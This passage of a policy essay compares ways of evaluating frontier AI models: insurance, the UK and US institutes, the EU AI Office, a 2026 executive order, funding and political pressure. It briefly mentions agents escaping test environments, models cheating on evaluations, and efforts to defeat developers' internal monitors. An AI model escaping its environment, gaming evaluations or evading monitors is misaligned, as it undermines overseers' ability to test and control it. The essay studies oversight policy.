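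He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses would help prevent catastrophes. This is plausible for model theft or for an agent escaping its test environment, because small incidents of this kind already happen and insurers can learn from them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where there might be no insurance claims until a disaster.

Insurance also works only if victims can win in court. If judges decide that a developer is not responsible for what criminals do with its model, the insurer will have no financial reason to prevent such crimes. Ball thinks developers should often not be held responsible for them.

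Weil believes Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to make insurance compulsory. The amendment would also have to rewrite the immunity for IVOs. Read literally, that immunity might protect an insurer that served as the IVO from claims over the catastrophe it had insured. Even with compulsory insurance, AI Frontiers would keep public oversight for the extreme risks that premiums leave out. It would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

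## Government evaluators of frontier AI

METR needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate the company's agents, and most government evaluators also depend on developers' consent. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models that developers agree to share. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a legal right to demand access, but it could not enforce that right until August 2026.

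| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | About £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | About $15 million in fiscal year 2026 | Over 125 staff in 2025, across all its work |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | No routine right before release |
| Access to models on sale | Voluntary, unless the weights are public | Voluntary, unless the weights are public | Legal right, under certain conditions |
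| Power to stop a release | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

### What the British and American institutes publish

UK AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, UK AISI reported on cheating by frontier models during evaluations and on its own attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally.

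UK AISI compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A certifier that blocks a dangerous closed model may therefore gain only a few months before a similar open model is freely available. Those months could still be valuable if software companies use them to fix the flaws the model can find.

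CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became CAISI in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in autumn 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to CAISI by June 2026, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration has not disclosed the terms of its agreements with AI companies.

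The public sees little of this work on American models. Since the joint tests of 2024, the evaluations of particular models on NIST's news list have been of Chinese models, including two from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The British institute separately reached the same conclusion for narrow hacking tasks. Two government laboratories that test the same model can catch each other's mistakes, at least when neither needs the developer's permission.

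### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the leading role to intelligence and security officials instead of CAISI. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

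Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, secured the shorter 30-day period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory.

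The order says that its testing provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. The provisions cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help an amateur make a biological weapon would not qualify for review under the order. CAISI's separate agreements do cover biological and chemical risks.

The government had no legal veto but still restricted models in practice, as when the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable.

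The administration finalised the tests by 3 August. A White House official gave no immediate details of what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

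Twenty-eight organisations, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. In a letter on the website of the advocacy group ARI (2026), they accepted that parts of it might need to stay secret, but warned that sharing it only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September.

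Evaluators have good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but this doesn't justify hiding the whole scheme. An examination board can publish its syllabus and pass mark without publishing the questions. If the NSA quietly raised the threshold so that a favoured company's model escaped review, outsiders would have no way to notice. At Brumadinho, TÜV SÜD at least stated its unusually low safety factor in its report.

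The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for income. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessment would add time to a short review, but it could catch the NSA's errors.

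### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

If the AI Office suspects that a model on sale in Europe explains how to make a biological weapon, it can demand the developer's documents and test results. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access to the model's source code as well as its ordinary interface.

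If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for refusing is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Office. It can issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and an alert can lead to an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs. This gives people outside the administration a formal way to report risks. Bernice Eddy had no such route in 1954; she could only tell her superiors, who let the polio vaccine programme continue. The panel cannot order anything, and the Commission can decide not to act.

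The developers' duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to learn how willing the Office is to use them.

The EU system also applies mostly after release. A developer does not need a certificate to launch a model, and models kept for internal use are largely outside the Office's authority. The EU can order a dangerous model off the market but, unlike the FDA with new drugs, it cannot require approval before release.

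For routine testing, the EU relies on developers and the evaluators they appoint. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise that both their own staff and qualified outside evaluators will test their models.

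This promise has two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's requirements. It can also skip the evaluation if it searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is realistic given how few evaluators exist, but it weakens the check when a danger is so new that qualified evaluators are not yet available.

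Under the Code, the developer still chooses the outside evaluator, which creates the same conflict of interest that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. The AI Office can recheck the evaluator's results by testing some of the same models itself. Its staff could do this for only a few models, and in 2025 the office invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with testing.

### Secrets, independence and legal force

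A government laboratory can use secret information about what attackers are trying to do. It might learn from an intelligence agency that a terrorist group is stuck on one step in making a pathogen, and test whether a model helps with that step. A private evaluator would probably have to guess which steps to test. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) suggests a compromise in which a small team with security clearances helps outside evaluators sharpen their tests but does not write the tests itself.

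A government laboratory does not risk losing a fee when it reports unfavorable results to a developer. Only the state can force a company to withdraw a model. Even under the FRONTIER Act's system of private verifiers, only the Secretary of Commerce could order an emergency suspension.

No single evaluator yet has all of these advantages. The NSA has access to government secrets, but the June order gives it no legal power over releases. The EU AI Office has legal power but no intelligence service of its own. The British institute has access to government secrets and more money than CAISI, but it still depends on developers' consent.

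Stein and colleagues would have public bodies run the most critical model tests and leave most other audits to supervised private firms, but their cases suggest that this division can change over time. In aviation and the life sciences, regulators learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidance and gradually let private auditors do more. Private auditing was easier to supervise once the state understood the work. The 737 MAX case shows that a regulator can delegate too much and lose the expertise it had built up.

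The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would give government evaluators both access to secret knowledge and legal power over developers. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Those that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

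The programme would include classified testing, attempts to break safeguards and assessments by independent third parties. But the bill as introduced sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that did badly, unless Congress acted on the programme's findings. Under the bill, the Energy Department would propose a permanent system of oversight within about a year, so the bill is better understood as a way to gather evidence for a later certification law.

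The FAA-style agency that Dario Amodei proposed in June 2026 comes closer to certification. He would also let authorised private bodies do some of the assessment, which could ease the shortage of government testers. The agency would then face the FAA's problem of keeping enough expertise to supervise its delegates. However, outside bodies would be safer delegates than Boeing's own employees were for the FAA.

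### Money and staff

The most common objection to government testing is that the state cannot hire people who could earn far more at an AI company, and CAISI's record supports it. According to the think tank IFP, the centre had roughly $15 million for fiscal year 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and part of a $10 million government loan. IFP estimated that even a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, thought the centre probably needed close to $100 million.

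At $250,000 for each employee's salary and benefits, $15 million would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing. In 2024, Stein and colleagues estimated that a public auditor in the United States or the EU might need hundreds, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They call this a rough approximation, and it assumes that staffing needs grow with the industry's revenue, which may be wrong. But revenue has grown enormously since then, so CAISI is probably too small even if the estimate was much too high.

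Other federal hiring has been slow too. The US Tech Force, a programme the June order relied on to recruit cybersecurity specialists, had hired 10 people by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The British institute shows that a government can do better. It recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and has advertised senior research posts at up to £145,000. A leading AI company might pay far more, but the salary is evidently enough for some people who want to do this work. The institute's budget, about six times CAISI's, has allowed it to build a sizeable team. Much of CAISI's difficulty therefore seems to come from funding decisions that Congress could change.

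### Political direction

Governments have interfered with their own evaluators more openly than clients usually do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was forced out after four days. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the administration carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

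Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings helped outside researchers, and praised CAISI's work on security flaws in Chinese models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, so either the pause was short or it did not apply to Chinese models, which American officials had less reason to protect.

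CAISI's official duties would make this worse if it became a certifier. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI must evaluate dangerous abilities, but also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards. The FAA once had a similar pair of duties, and it remained sympathetic to manufacturers after the law stopped requiring it to promote aviation.

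Putting the NSA in charge avoids some of these commercial duties but creates another conflict. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which was in a contract dispute with Anthropic in the months before Trump signed the order. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a warning from Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. In October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), which moved AI policy further towards agencies that work mostly in secret.

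Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must generally pass a security assessment and register with the government. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and their models should give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000. The risks listed in the standard include discrimination, privacy violations and content that undermines the socialist system. The review has legal force, but much of it protects the government from criticism rather than people from dangerous models. It also doesn't cover models that companies develop but don't offer to the public.

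Democratic governments can reduce this danger by giving the evaluator's head a fixed term, requiring the evaluator to publish its results, and limiting the law to named risks. None of these safeguards protected CAISI in June. International cooperation also helps. In July the British and American institutes jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If both institutes had access to American models, one could publish a warning that the other's government wanted to suppress, unless their agreements with the developers forbade it.

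### Access and speed

Developers grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. An institute that embarrassed a company might get less access to its next model. This risk resembles the pressure that METR described, even though developers pay the institutes no fee. It may partly explain why CAISI's recent public evaluations cover Chinese open-weight models, though political pressure could explain that equally well.

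CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* predicts that American companies will take part in voluntary testing, if only to prevent stricter rules. But they could become less willing if they stopped fearing those rules. The EU's arrangement is better in this respect because the AI Office can fine a developer that refuses access.

Evaluators also depend on developers for computing. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing for one short inquiry. CAISI's entire 2026 budget would have paid for fewer than 40 such inquiries. The British institute is less dependent because it has priority access to the government's supercomputers.

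Government evaluators can test a model quickly. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared before Moonshot had released the model's weights. A 30-day review is therefore feasible for a limited set of tests, but it would leave very little time for a study in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help.

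Government evaluators have been much slower to build new tests and standards. CAISI announced a partnership with the testing company Scale AI in February 2025, and the partnership's first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, appeared 20 months later. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem, and the best answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

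These findings are useful, but Scale is not a disinterested partner. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. When a public laboratory lacks the staff to build its own tests, its suppliers can reintroduce a private conflict of interest.

CAISI's guidance on measuring how much a model helps an amateur, the central question in testing for biological risk, is also still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027, and by then developers will probably have released several more generations of models. Giving the work to private evaluators would not remove the delay, because they face the same scientific uncertainty. But an agency with more staff could update interim rules while the research continued.
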